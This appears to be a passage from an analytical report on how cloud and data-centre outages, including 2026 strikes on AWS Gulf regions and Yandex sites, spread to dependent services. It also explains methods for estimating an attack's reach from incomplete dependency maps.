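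The complaints can disappear when they are most needed. Downdetector, which collects them, relied on Cloudflare and had trouble during the November 2025 Cloudflare outage. Pingoru's *Ookla incident* (2025) shows that the record of that trouble stayed open for 22 hours. A tester who used only Downdetector's data for that day might have mistaken missing reports for working services.

Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports that Parametrix, which monitors clouds and sells insurance against their outages, estimated that the AWS outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated only the losses that insurers would pay. Its range was $38 million to $581 million, and it expected most outcomes to be near the lower end. If insurers paid $40 million, that would be less than a tenth of the total loss Parametrix estimated.

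Much of the gap comes from the waiting period, the number of hours a policyholder must go without service before the insurance pays. According to CyberCube's analysis in Insurance Journal (2025), most waiting periods are eight to 12 hours and the disruption lasted 15 to 16 hours. Parametrix, however, found two critical phases, one of about two hours and 36 minutes and another of seven and a half hours. A company that lost service only in the second phase would have had no claim under an eight-hour policy, so a company can go a whole working day without a service and have no insured loss. Policies also often cap payments for failures at a supplier, according to Actuarial Review.

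CyberCube also says the outage probably affected almost 70,000 organisations, including more than 2,000 large ones, while Gerace reports more than 1,000 companies. The larger figure comes from CyberCube's model of which organisations use which clouds. That model is a kind of dependency map, so testing another map against it shows only whether the two agree. Claims data would be a better test, although it covers only policyholders. Parametrix's *AWS Outage* (2025) says the company identified affected customers within hours and had paid claims by 1 December.

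### Failover drills

A past outage tests only the links that happened to break. In a failover drill, engineers switch off a zone or supplier on purpose and watch what stops. Beforehand, they write down what the map predicts and set a limit for ending the drill, such as 1% of requests failing. They begin with a small share of the traffic and increase it if nothing unexpected happens. The drill has to last long enough for stored addresses and sign-in tokens to expire, or a service may pass by using old copies. Engineers also test moving the work back to the original zone or supplier.

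Cloudflare found a problem by testing gradually as it replaced its storage, according to Robinson and Trautmann. Engineers first sent copies of new data to the new store while users still relied on the old one. They then let a few internal services use both stores and compared the answers. Some users could have saved a value and immediately read back the previous one, so the engineers temporarily reversed the change. They wrote a test that switched rapidly between saving and reading, and used it to check their repair. A drill that counted only failed requests would have missed this problem, since every request succeeded.

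The hardest part of an outage to reproduce in a drill is the behaviour of other customers. Suppose 20 customers each plan to start 50 servers in a second zone, which has 200 spare. Each customer's drill succeeds because the other 19 are not using the spare servers that day. In a real outage, all 20 request servers at once, and there are only enough for four of them.

Something similar happened in London on 20 October 2026, when one of the three zones in a Google Cloud region lost power. Google Cloud says a generator test six days earlier had revealed a problem, and the site was running on one of its two main grid connections during the repair when that connection failed. The control system detected voltage on the disconnected line and did not start the generators, and the batteries ran out in about seven minutes. A test with both lines connected might not have exposed this mistake.

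Google says its regional services are designed to withstand the loss of a zone, and several did. Its Bigtable database moved customers with suitable backups to other zones, as planned. Other services had trouble in zones that never lost power, mainly because the sudden demand used up their spare capacity, causing some failovers to fail, and because some control systems kept sending requests to components in the failed zone. Apigee X, which manages companies' APIs, was supposed to keep three copies of its data in three zones, but a scheduling mistake had put two of them in the zone that failed. A map based on where the copies were running would have predicted this failure, which a map based on the design would have missed. Google's first full account also lists its AI prediction and speech recognition services among those affected, so losing one zone could have disrupted a scribe that used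 them.

Power returned to the data halls 80 minutes after the batteries ran out, but the main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes. Storage devices had stopped without shutting down properly, and engineers had to check them before letting customers back in. In a planned drill, engineers usually move work away first and leave the machines running, so there is little to repair afterwards. Google is now expanding its tests of complete power loss. No operator will destroy its own chips and files for a test, so even these tests can't measure how customers would manage without them.

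### Software faults and physical loss

The AWS and Google outages of 2025 began in software and left the buildings intact. They tested links through databases, sign-in and control planes, but not whether two services share a building or a power supply, or whether the only copy of a file is in one room. A map could get all of those physical details wrong and still score 100% for both precision and recall on these outages.

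Some rules that work for software faults are wrong for physical loss. A map that treated running servers as safe would have gained precision in the AWS outage. But if a building burns down, its running servers are lost with it, and customers without spare servers elsewhere depend on being able to start new ones. The mapmaker should therefore score the two kinds of event separately, and record when each link last failed or was last tested. London is a useful test of sudden power loss, but the equipment survived and Google could switch it back on. After a strike or a serious fire, displaced customers may need the spare capacity for months.

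The hospital could block North's address every month, and North's own software could fail ten times, and South would take over each time. These events wouldn't affect data centre A, where South's sign-in system runs, so the hospital's map would match every result until A lost power.

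## What the 2026 strikes on data centres disrupted

The fire in Daejeon and the power failure in London each stopped one site or zone. In 2026, strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia damaged several data centres within days of each other, including some that customers were using to back each other up. The damage reached users in four ways, which have different remedies:

- Direct hosting: a service ran in a building that failed.
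- Shared company platform: a service relied on a system that its owner runs for all its users, such as sign-in or payments, so people far from the damage lost it too.
- Lost capacity: the surviving sites had no room for displaced work.
- Lost data: the only copy of some files was in the damaged building.

Companies rarely say which of these applied to them, so outsiders usually have to infer it from who hosted what and what failed when.

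### How many Gulf data centres AWS lost

AWS has one region in the UAE, with three availability zones, and another in Bahrain. Iranian strikes damaged both at the beginning of March 2026. News reports give different totals, mostly because they use "data centre" to mean a building, a zone or a whole region:

| What is counted | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings struck directly | 2 | 0 |
| Buildings damaged by a strike nearby | 0 | 1 |
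| Zones badly impaired in early March | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Where AWS could not restore data | 1 zone | The whole region |

Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) counts three damaged data centres, which is the sum of the first two rows. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* counts three zones. The totals happen to match, but a zone can contain several buildings, and neither total shows how many undamaged ones also stopped.

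Reports of the permanent losses differ more. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) refers to a single facility in Bahrain, and the Council on Foreign Relations article places the lost data at two of the three damaged facilities. AWS describes a larger loss, covering one UAE zone and everything stored only in the Bahrain region. AWS is the better source because it knows how its zones are arranged.

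The Bahrain region got worse after the first strike. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates the disruption of a second zone, which took the whole region offline, to April. The region was probably already failing about a week before April, because two companies that run their services on AWS reported serious trouble there in late March. *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (Kong, 2026) reports rising errors on 23 March. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (MongoDB, 2026) reports that customers could not modify their databases on 26 March, and that the databases were not operational by 1 April.

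### Why the other zones were not enough

The first UAE zone failed on 1 March. AWS reported that the fire service cut all power to a burning data centre, including its generators, and that AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. A map that rates buildings by their hours of backup power would not show this risk, because the generators were shut off regardless of how much fuel they had. Water from firefighting caused further damage at some of the sites.

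At this stage the region was mostly working as designed. S3, AWS's file-storage service, operated normally, and AWS said customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. Customers who had to move to the remaining zones had more difficulty. Many wanted new servers there at once, so AWS warned of delays and suggested trying other types of server. Some networking commands failed because they needed information from the zone that was down. Customers also could not move public internet addresses from failed servers to working ones until AWS fixed this about 13 hours after the strike.

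Four hours after that fix, a second zone lost power, and customers who had just moved into it had to move again. S3 is designed to survive the total loss of one zone, so with two down, many requests to store or retrieve files failed. Nobody could start new servers anywhere in the region, although AWS said servers already running in the third zone should be unaffected. The outage also disrupted the console customers use to manage their AWS services, which they needed to move out of the region.

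Databases can fail in the same way. A typical MongoDB database keeps three copies, and a majority of them must agree on which one accepts new data. With one copy in each zone, the database keeps working if one zone is lost, but losing two leaves only one copy, so the database stops accepting changes even though that copy is intact. One remedy MongoDB offered was to add copies in another region. With two extra copies, three out of five would still be working, which is a majority.

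Zones protect customers well only if they fail independently, and in a war the same attacker can hit two of them in one day. The strikes caused what would be called a common-cause failure if it were a software fault, although the zones shared no faulty part.

By 3 March AWS had S3 storing and retrieving new files using the equipment that still worked, but retrieving many older files still depended on repairing the damaged zones. The third zone had no reported direct hit, but some services there had trouble because they relied on the other two. By September AWS was listing the third zone as affected too.

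Fortune (2026) described the early disruption as localised and limited compared with AWS's software outages, which had spread around the world. That was fair about its geographical reach, but the Gulf outage continued for months, while the software outage of October 2025 lasted less than a day.

### From several hours to several months

AWS's public estimates of the UAE recovery time kept growing:

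| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery several hours away |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in one zone; repairs continuing in the other two |

This does not show that AWS was careless, because engineers could not fully inspect a building while the fire service controlled it, and the fighting had not ended. But a customer who waited because recovery seemed close would have lost valuable time.

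A safer rule does not use the supplier's estimate. If a function can tolerate an outage of *T* hours and moving it takes *m* hours, the move has to begin within *T* − *m* hours. For example, if a function can tolerate 48 hours and takes 30 to move, there are 18 hours to decide. In the UAE, the second zone failed about 17 hours after the first.

Public records of the outage can also be misleading about when it ended. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's notices about Bahrain, marks the incident as resolved on 21 April, when the region was offline. MongoDB marked its own incident resolved on 3 September to make its status page easier to use, but said in the same notice that the problem was continuing. A program that calculated outage lengths from these records would get both wrong.

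### Banks, websites and software suppliers in the Gulf

The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* reports intermittent outages at the time in the digital services of four UAE banks: Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. The newspaper says it was unclear whether the damage at AWS had caused the outages.

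Direct hosting on AWS is the most likely explanation for the disruption at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, and a weaker guess for the other three. EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, reports that the bank blamed "regional IT disruptions" for problems with its mobile banking and contact centre. The Stack notes that the bank did not mention AWS, but cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said the outage had affected financial institutions that rely on AWS. Another possible cause is heavy traffic, since a bank's app can slow down in the first days of a war when many worried customers check their balances at once.

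EnterpriseAM's own case is clearer because the publisher knew that AWS hosted its website in the UAE. The site was down for more than a day before the publisher switched to a backup in another country. EnterpriseAM also describes trouble with online orders, but doesn't name the shops or delivery companies or show that they used AWS. It reports that companies and government bodies with backup services in several AWS regions were unaffected. MongoDB said more cautiously that customers with copies in unaffected zones or regions might see little or no impact.

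Kong makes software that controls and directs API traffic, and its Bahrain region hosted the control plane for some customers. As the region failed, its control functions became unreliable, but the data plane kept passing customers' traffic. By 2 April Kong had no date for restoring the region and was advising customers to move to its regions in the EU, Australia, India or the United States.

The effects on AI services are harder to trace. In mid-November, AWS still listed Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and run their own, as disrupted in the UAE. AWS gave nearly all of the well over a hundred services on its list the same severity, so the list doesn't show how many requests failed. Customers who used Bedrock's worldwide routing may have had little disruption, while a company that had to process data inside the UAE could have lost access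 to its model entirely.

### The data that AWS could not restore

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data and other resources that existed only in the first UAE zone to fail, or only in the Bahrain region. The damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and exceeded what the region's redundancy could withstand. AWS did not say how much data or how many customers this affected.

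Customers whose only copy was in the UAE zone had no warning, because it lost power on the first day. In Bahrain, most of the region was still running on 3 March, when AWS advised customers to copy important data elsewhere, and the databases there began to fail about three weeks later. From 2 March, AWS had suggested that UAE customers recover in other regions, ideally in Europe. Those who moved to Bahrain had to move again within a month.

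AWS, quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), said most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%. The claim also counts customers rather than essential functions, so it could hide a small organisation that lost its only copy of its records.

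AWS said it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. Until then, the customers who left need space elsewhere. An executive at an AWS partner company told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce inference capacity is, which suggests that AI customers may have found moving harder than most other customers did.

### The September strikes on Ukrainian data centres

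Russian strikes in late September 2026 damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). They also hit infrastructure belonging to two large telecommunications companies, Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Ukrainian officials said a strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

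Those households lost their internet connection, which is different from losing a service that ran in a data centre. Internet providers often keep network equipment in the same buildings as other companies' servers, so damage to one building can cause both kinds of loss. Because the strikes also hit telecommunications sites, the household figure can't be attributed to data centres alone. It also leaves out people elsewhere whose websites or business software ran in the damaged buildings.

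As in the Iberian blackout, users who had lost their connection would have been unable to reach AI services that were running normally elsewhere. Some could have switched to mobile internet, unless the damage had also weakened the mobile network.

### Three of Yandex's six data centres

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with email, taxis, food delivery, payments and a cloud business. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian strikes hit three of its six data centres. Two shut down completely, and several modules at the third stopped working. After the last strike, Yandex said its cloud platform was running in emergency mode and the remaining infrastructure was unstable.

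The strikes disrupted more than 80 Yandex Cloud services, including the API for YandexGPT, the company's language model. A tool that called this API could have failed even if it ran in another company's undamaged building. Antoniuk reports that the cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but Yandex did not disclose how many the strikes had affected. That figure is therefore an upper limit on the customers cut off directly, and it does not count the people who used those customers' services.

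The reported effects had different causes and different degrees of support:

| Reported effect | Likely route | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Email, file storage, payments and taxi orders failed | Shared company platform | Many user reports; Yandex acknowledged the outages |
| Taxi and food apps failed in six other countries | Shared company platform | User and press reports |
| Cloud customers' software stopped | Direct hosting | Yandex confirmed disruption, but not how many customers |
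| News sites, a restaurant app, an airport and glucose monitoring had problems | Direct hosting | Press reports; the cause is mostly an inference |
| Cloud customers had to look beyond Yandex's other sites | Lost capacity | Yandex's advice to customers |
| 2.84% of cloud customers' data is gone | Lost data | Yandex confirmed it |
| AI training suffered | Lost capacity | No confirmed damage to the supercomputers |

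Meduza (2026) describes users who could not reach their money through Yandex Pay, including one who said they could not buy food. Yandex replied that the funds were safe, which was little help that day to someone without another card, and could not say when everything would work again.

People could not order taxis or food through Yandex in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and users reported similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. The most likely reason is that Yandex runs the apps for these countries on systems in Russia. A supervisor in one of the six countries who mapped only domestic data centres would have had no reason to expect the outage.

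Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, also runs on a shared platform. Alice and some smart home devices reportedly stopped working in some households. The speakers were undamaged, but they depend on remote computers to process requests.

### Other companies' services in Russia

More than a dozen services that other companies hosted with Yandex also reportedly had trouble. Antoniuk lists retailers, internet providers, fitness businesses, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian part of TikTok. Meduza adds news websites, the app of the restaurant chain Vkusno i Tochka, Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg, and continuous glucose monitoring services.

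Meduza reports problems reaching the airport's online services. It does not report that air traffic control failed or that flights were cancelled. Russian airports had closed at times in 2026 for other reasons, so a delayed flight that week would be poor evidence of a dependency on Yandex.

Disruption to glucose monitoring could have had more serious effects. People with diabetes wear a sensor that measures their glucose every few minutes, and an app shows the readings or shares them with a relative or doctor. If only the sharing failed, patients could still see their own levels, but if the app needed a remote server to show any reading, they would have had to use a finger-prick test. The reports do not show which happened, so a map should record the link as probable and leave its grade of reliance open until the service's makers explain it.

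As of 19 October, some services were still failing. The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) quotes a Moscow journalist who could not sign in to Yandex Pay, though Yandex was still charging him for a music subscription that did not work. He paid for most things with another bank's card. The article says that for many Russians the outages were mostly a temporary inconvenience. People without a second card and small businesses that took orders only through Yandex may have been affected more seriously.

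### The supercomputers and the bots

The three damaged data centres housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which the company uses to train AI models. By 12 October, Yandex had not disclosed whether the strikes had damaged the supercomputers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the strikes are likely to set back Russian AI because the machines use Nvidia A100s, American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. That is a reasonable inference if the chips burned or got wet. If the buildings lost only power and cooling, Yandex could resume training once it had repaired the buildings or moved the chips. Either way, the loss of training would not explain why YandexGPT's API failed, because the API depends on inference.

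A more popular claim was that the strikes had silenced Russian propaganda, though the Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed it. Meduza reports that cybersecurity experts saw Russian bot traffic fall to 49% of its usual level, and that President Volodymyr Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media because there were fewer bots.

Even if the 49% figure is correct, it may have little to do with propaganda. In network measurements, a bot is any automated program. Yandex's search engine uses bots to read web pages, and its cloud customers use them to check prices or copy data. All could stop when the data centres failed. But fake social media accounts can run from rented computers or phones anywhere.

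A better test would start with accounts that researchers had identified as propaganda before 8 October. The link would be much more convincing if those accounts stopped posting when particular Yandex systems failed and resumed when the systems recovered. Without such evidence, the claim does not belong on a dependency map.

### Yandex's recovery up to December

Moving work to Yandex's undamaged sites was difficult because so much had failed at once. For example, if a company has six equal sites, each 70% busy, and loses two and a half of them, it has 3.5 sites' worth of capacity left. Its work needs 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 sites' worth, so about a sixth of that work cannot run. Yandex's real sites are not equal, and the company did not publish their spare capacity. It advised cloud customers to consider recovery plans that did not rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud. Russian state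 media reported that Yandex had agreed with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to help customers move.

On 10 October, Yandex also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes and other attacks. This may make it harder for customers to claim compensation, which some might have counted on to pay for a temporary replacement.

On 10 November, Yandex said engineers had restored access to 97.16% of customers' cloud data. It said the other 2.84% was lost because of critical equipment damage and because those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) reports that customers who had used Yandex's backup tools kept all their data, and that Yandex did not explain how it had calculated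 the percentages or say how many customers had lost data.

It is also unclear what the percentages are a share of. Meduza reports the loss as 2.84% of the data stored in Yandex Cloud, while The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports it as about 3% of the data that the strikes affected. If the damaged sites held half of all the data, 2.84% of the total would be 5.7% of the data at those sites. A customer estimating the risk to a single building would need the share lost at the damaged sites.

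Yandex's file-storage service for the public did better. *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), from the business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the company had restored access to 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk by 2 December. This is possibly because Yandex decides how many copies of Disk files to keep, while its cloud customers had to arrange their own backups. The remaining 0.01% can still be a lot of files. On a service with ten billion files, it would be a million.

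Restored files do not prove that every service had returned to normal. Attacks on Russian data centres also continued. In mid-October, a strike hit one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Восстановление после атак* (Ветохин, 2026), an article in a Russian regional news outlet, describes attacks in October and November. Yandex has since turned on backups by default for new virtual machines. Yandex is also spreading its cloud over new, separate sites in Russia's regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* describes the new sites as secret, so customers may not be able to check how far apart they are.

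### Distance, moving abroad and speed of recovery

Distance alone did not protect the customers of AWS or Yandex. AWS keeps the zones in a region within about 100 km of each other, while Yandex's three damaged sites were more than 200 km apart, in different parts of Russia. Those distances are ample protection against a fire or flood, and usually against a local power failure, but they were not enough against an attacker able to strike across a country. Even AWS's Bahrain and UAE regions, several hundred kilometres apart, failed during the same war. To capture this risk, a map needs to record which sites are within reach of the same conflict as well as how far apart they are.

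AWS's customers had more places to restart, because the company already had regions in Europe, Asia and the United States that could take over for a customer with a recent backup. Some customers had fewer options, because governments in the Gulf often want data about their residents to stay in the country. A hospital that must keep its records in the UAE can't simply restart in Europe. It might keep the records there and send a few urgent requests to a model abroad, if the law allowed it.

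Yandex's customers had fewer options. Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, and AWS and Microsoft stopped accepting new Russian business in 2022. Yandex turned to competing Russian clouds for help, so customers who moved remained exposed to the same war, though they no longer depended on a single company's buildings.

Yandex appears to have recovered faster than AWS, restoring access to 97% of cloud customers' data 33 days after the first strike. More than six months after the strikes in the Gulf, AWS was still repairing two UAE zones and had given up on restoring data in the third. The comparison is rough because Yandex reported a percentage of data while AWS reported on zones and regions, and the damage may have been worse in the Gulf. Yandex also had a stronger reason to repair its sites quickly, since it had no foreign regions where it could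 place most of its customers.

Individual customers could recover in the reverse order. EnterpriseAM's website was restored from a backup abroad after little more than a day, while the data centre it had used was still down. Some Yandex users were still waiting for ordinary services 11 days after the first strike, although the company was on its way to restoring most of its data. A supervisor who asked only when the damaged buildings would reopen would have misjudged both cases.

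## Estimating an attack's reach from an incomplete map

A supervisor planning for the next strike on a data centre will have an incomplete map. Records of ordinary outages are plentiful, but using them to fill the gaps could understate the damage. On the night of 11 November 2026, for example, AWS had trouble in Tokyo for five hours and 45 minutes. AWS reports that new servers failed to start or connect, mainly in one zone, while existing ones kept running unless customers changed their network settings. Someone who had studied only outages like this would have expected the Gulf strikes to cause a few hours' disruption in one zone, with no loss of data.

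### How an attack differs from an accident

Availability zones are also built with accidents in mind. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists events that should not affect two zones at once: power and water failures, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. Attacks are not on the list, and they can break four assumptions behind the design:

| Assumption | What an attack can do |
|---|---|
| One event reaches only one zone | Hit several distant sites |
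| The lost zone soon returns | Cause damage that takes months to repair |
| Another zone still has a copy of the data | Damage every zone that holds a copy |
| Zones fail independently | Expose all of them through one decision |

AWS spaces its zones to balance risk against network speed. Data Center Dynamics quotes an AWS executive, DeSantis, as saying that greater distance reduces risk, but with diminishing returns after a handful of miles. Distance also slows the network, and AWS aims for a round trip of about one millisecond, which limits the fibre between two zones to roughly 100 km. This spacing is sensible for fires and tornadoes but protects much less against drones.

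Long repairs change how much spare capacity customers need, because a second zone is more likely to fail before the first is restored. Customers who lose a zone for six months rely on the others for more than 700 times as long as customers who lose one for six hours. If *n* zones share the load equally and *k* of them fail, the spare capacity needed is *k*/(*n* − *k*) of normal demand. With three zones, that is 50% for one failure and 200% for two.

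An accident can destroy data too. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) mentions the 2021 fire at a data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud, in which some customers lost their backups because they were stored in the building that burned down. A copy in another zone would have survived that fire, but might not have survived a series of strikes. Copying data out after the first strike is also risky. MongoDB reported that by the time the Bahrain region had failed, customers could no longer move, back up or restore their databases there.

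The assumption that zones fail independently distorts a forecast most. AWS's *Zonal services* explains that some services fail independently in each zone because their parts do not rely on parts in other zones. That claim is about software and equipment, and it can be true even if one enemy could attack all the zones. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. Now suppose the losses come instead from a war, which has a 2% chance of happening that year and would give each zone a separate 50% chance of being lost. Each zone still has a 1% chance of being lost, so single-zone failure rates would look the same, but the chance of losing at least two is now 1%, more than 30 times higher.

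Attackers also choose their targets. According to Haranas, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Attackers' stated motives are not always reliable, and Markovic notes that Gulf states became targets because they hosted American bases. Under either explanation, two sites in different countries could be at risk together without sharing any equipment. A map should therefore record who owns each site and which conflicts could reach it.

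Wolde-Lule's opinion article *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don’t help* argues that redundancy fails against a real threat, and calls for edge computing, which spreads work over smaller sites near users. The claim about redundancy goes too far, since AWS customers running in several UAE zones came through the first strike. Smaller sites would reduce what one strike could destroy, but they could still all depend on one sign-in system.

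### Gaps that make a forecast too small or too large

A missing dependency usually makes the forecast too small, because the calculation keeps a service running when it would actually stop. South's sign-in system is an example. A map can also overrate a backup. On 2 March, Kong was moving services into the two Bahrain zones that still worked. According to AWS, the whole region became unavailable in April, after a second zone was disrupted. A map that listed the two zones as a backup would have been right at first but wrong by the end of April.

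Substitutes and spare capacity that are missing from the map make the estimate too high. A clinic may have an old dictation tool that nobody mentioned, or a supplier may be able to pause training and use the chips for inference. During the Gulf outage, Amazon said that many of its Bahrain customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. A forecast that counted every Bahrain customer as cut off until the region reopened would have been much too high.

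These errors do not reliably cancel out, because they matter at different times. Missing dependencies tend to matter in the first minutes, when services stop, while substitutes often take hours or days to arrange. The same map can therefore underestimate an outage's reach on the first day and overestimate it in the second month, so it helps to forecast the two periods separately.

### Bounds for the loss of data centre A

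North and South together receive 1,000 requests a second at the peak. Losing A leaves 500 of these unserved if South's sign-in system runs elsewhere, and all 1,000 if it runs in A. An analyst who doesn't know where the system runs should report both possible losses, 50% and 100%.

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that it runs in A. The average is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%.

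Neither possible outcome leaves 60% of requests unserved. Someone who prepared for 60% would prepare for slightly too much disruption in four cases out of five and far too little in the fifth.

The average is more useful to a supervisor or insurer with many similar cases. Across 100 pairs of providers like North and South, each with an independent 20% chance of a hidden dependency, the overall share of unserved requests would usually be between 56% and 64%. But if all the second providers bought sign-in from the same company, the result would again be close to either 50% or 100%.

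Real maps have more than one gap. Ten uncertain links can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, but with an AND/OR graph an analyst needs only two calculations to find the smallest and largest possible reach of an attack. For the smallest, the analyst leaves out every uncertain dependency and includes every uncertain substitute. For the largest, the analyst does the opposite. Every other combination falls between these two results, because an extra dependency can't keep a failing service running and an extra substitute can't make a service fail.

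This shortcut doesn't always work for overload models. A hidden dependency might stop some users from sending requests, which could keep a backup site from being overwhelmed. An analyst using such a model should also run some of the combinations in between.

The limits also cover only gaps the analyst has thought of. Before the hospital suspected anything about South's sign-in system, both of its calculations would have given 50%, and the range would have looked reassuringly narrow.

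### Estimating the chance of a missing link

The mapmaker can base the 20% on answers already collected from suppliers. If 25 suppliers have answered the question about sign-in and five of them revealed a dependency that was missing from the map, 20% is a reasonable estimate for the next supplier. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 41%, which puts the average share of unserved requests between 53% and 70%. Suppliers who refuse to answer may be more likely to have a missing dependency than those who answer, so the estimate for them should probably be higher.

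Small chances add up when a service has several parts. Suppose South also needs a licence check, a content filter and a settings database, and each of its four supporting systems has a 10% chance of running in A. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one runs there is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

The four systems' locations probably aren't independent, because the same engineers may have put them all in one place. Without assuming how the locations are related, the analyst can still say that the probability that at least one system is in A is no lower than 10%, if the four are always together, and no higher than 40%, if no two are ever in A together.

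### Choosing what to ask next

When time is short, the mapmaker should start with the question whose answer could change the forecast most. To find it, the analyst can vary one unknown at a time and keep the others at their usual values:

| Unknown | Unserved, best case | Unserved, worst case | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does South's sign-in system run in A? | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Can South take 150 extra requests a second, or only 50? | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
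| Do 100 of the requests with no recorded alternative have one outside South? | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

Together, the three unknowns give a range of 35% to 100%. It makes sense to ask first whether the sign-in system runs in A, because if it does, South's spare capacity makes no difference and doesn't need to be measured.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change a decision, even if it would have a large effect on the forecast. Suppose the hospital could add a third supplier for £20,000 a year, which would save it £400,000 if A and South failed together. If South depends on A, the third supplier is worth paying for when the yearly chance of losing A is above 5%. If there is only a 20% chance that South depends on A, the threshold is 25%. The hospital may have no good estimate of the chance of an attack, but if it thinks the figure is between 5% and 25%, what it should do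 depends on South's answer.

The value of the answer can also be put in money. At a 10% yearly chance of losing A, the expected loss without a third supplier is

0.1 × 0.2 × £400,000 = £8,000,

so the hospital would not spend £20,000 to avoid it. If it learned that the dependency existed, the expected loss would rise to £40,000, and buying the third supplier would leave it £20,000 better off. There is a 20% chance of that answer, so asking the question is worth £4,000 a year on average. If the third supplier cost £50,000 instead, the hospital would not buy it whatever South said, and for this decision the answer would be worth nothing.

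A supplier's answer would settle the matter only if it were reliable, and a supplier may deny a dependency by mistake. Suppose South always answers correctly when the system is elsewhere, but wrongly denies the dependency a quarter of the time when the system is in A. A denial would then lower the chance of a hidden dependency from 20% to about 6% (0.05/0.85). Passing a failover test with A's addresses blocked would lower it further, provided the test also blocked South's own connection to A.

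### Estimating unseen dependants from two lists

The analyst may also not know how many institutions depend on a data centre. The two-list method, used earlier for a hospital's own tools, can give an estimate. Suppose a supervisor finds 60 institutions that rely on A from banks' registers of suppliers, and 50 from a survey, with 30 on both lists. The estimated total is

60 × 50/30 = 100.

The two lists contain 80 different names, so about 20 institutions are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 84 to 115 institutions in total, which would leave about 4 to 35 on neither list.

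Matching errors can raise the estimate. If five institutions appear under different company names on the two lists, the supervisor will count only 25 matches, and the estimate will rise to 120. The names therefore need checking before anyone reports many unseen dependants.

Shared blind spots push the estimate down, often by much more. The method uses the share of one list that appears on the other to judge how complete each list is. If both lists find the same easy cases, they overlap heavily and look nearly complete. Suppose 150 institutions really depend on A. Each list has an 80% chance of finding any of the 50 large ones, but only a 10% chance of finding any of the 100 small ones:

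| | Large | Small | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real number | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Expected on each list | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Expected on both | 32 | 1 | 33 |

The method gives 50 × 50/33 ≈ 76, about half the real number. Treating the two groups separately would give the right totals on average, but the estimate for small institutions would be very unreliable because only one is expected to appear on both lists. No calculation can count institutions that neither list could have found, such as those that buy the service through a reseller and don't know where it runs.

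Amazon's press releases are a real but extreme example. Amazon (2019) named 19 Middle Eastern customers and partners when it opened its Bahrain region. In 2021, Amazon named 11 customers in the wider area when it announced its UAE region. Eight names are on both lists, so the method estimates a total of about 26. Yet both releases mention tens of thousands of customers. Amazon presumably chose well-known companies that were happy to be named, and it chose many of the same ones both times.

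The estimate will instead be too high if one list covers mainly banks and the other mainly hospitals, because few names will be on both. When two lists were compiled in similar ways, it is safer to read the result as a minimum.

An estimate of 20 unseen institutions does not measure the harm they would suffer. Unseen institutions are often smaller than listed ones, so adding 25% to the number of affected users would probably be too much. But a small institution can run an essential function, so the supervisor should not assume that all 20 could manage without the service.

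### An insurance model built from few events

Insurers have to plan for failures that have rarely or never happened. Lopez and Nkameni's July 2026 paper therefore separates two situations. In the ordinary one, customers have outages independently, and the researchers assign each cloud company a yearly probability of causing one. In the stress scenario, a cloud company fails for all its customers at once. The researchers consider the probability of this event impossible to estimate accurately, so they assign none and ask only how much the insurer would lose if it happened.

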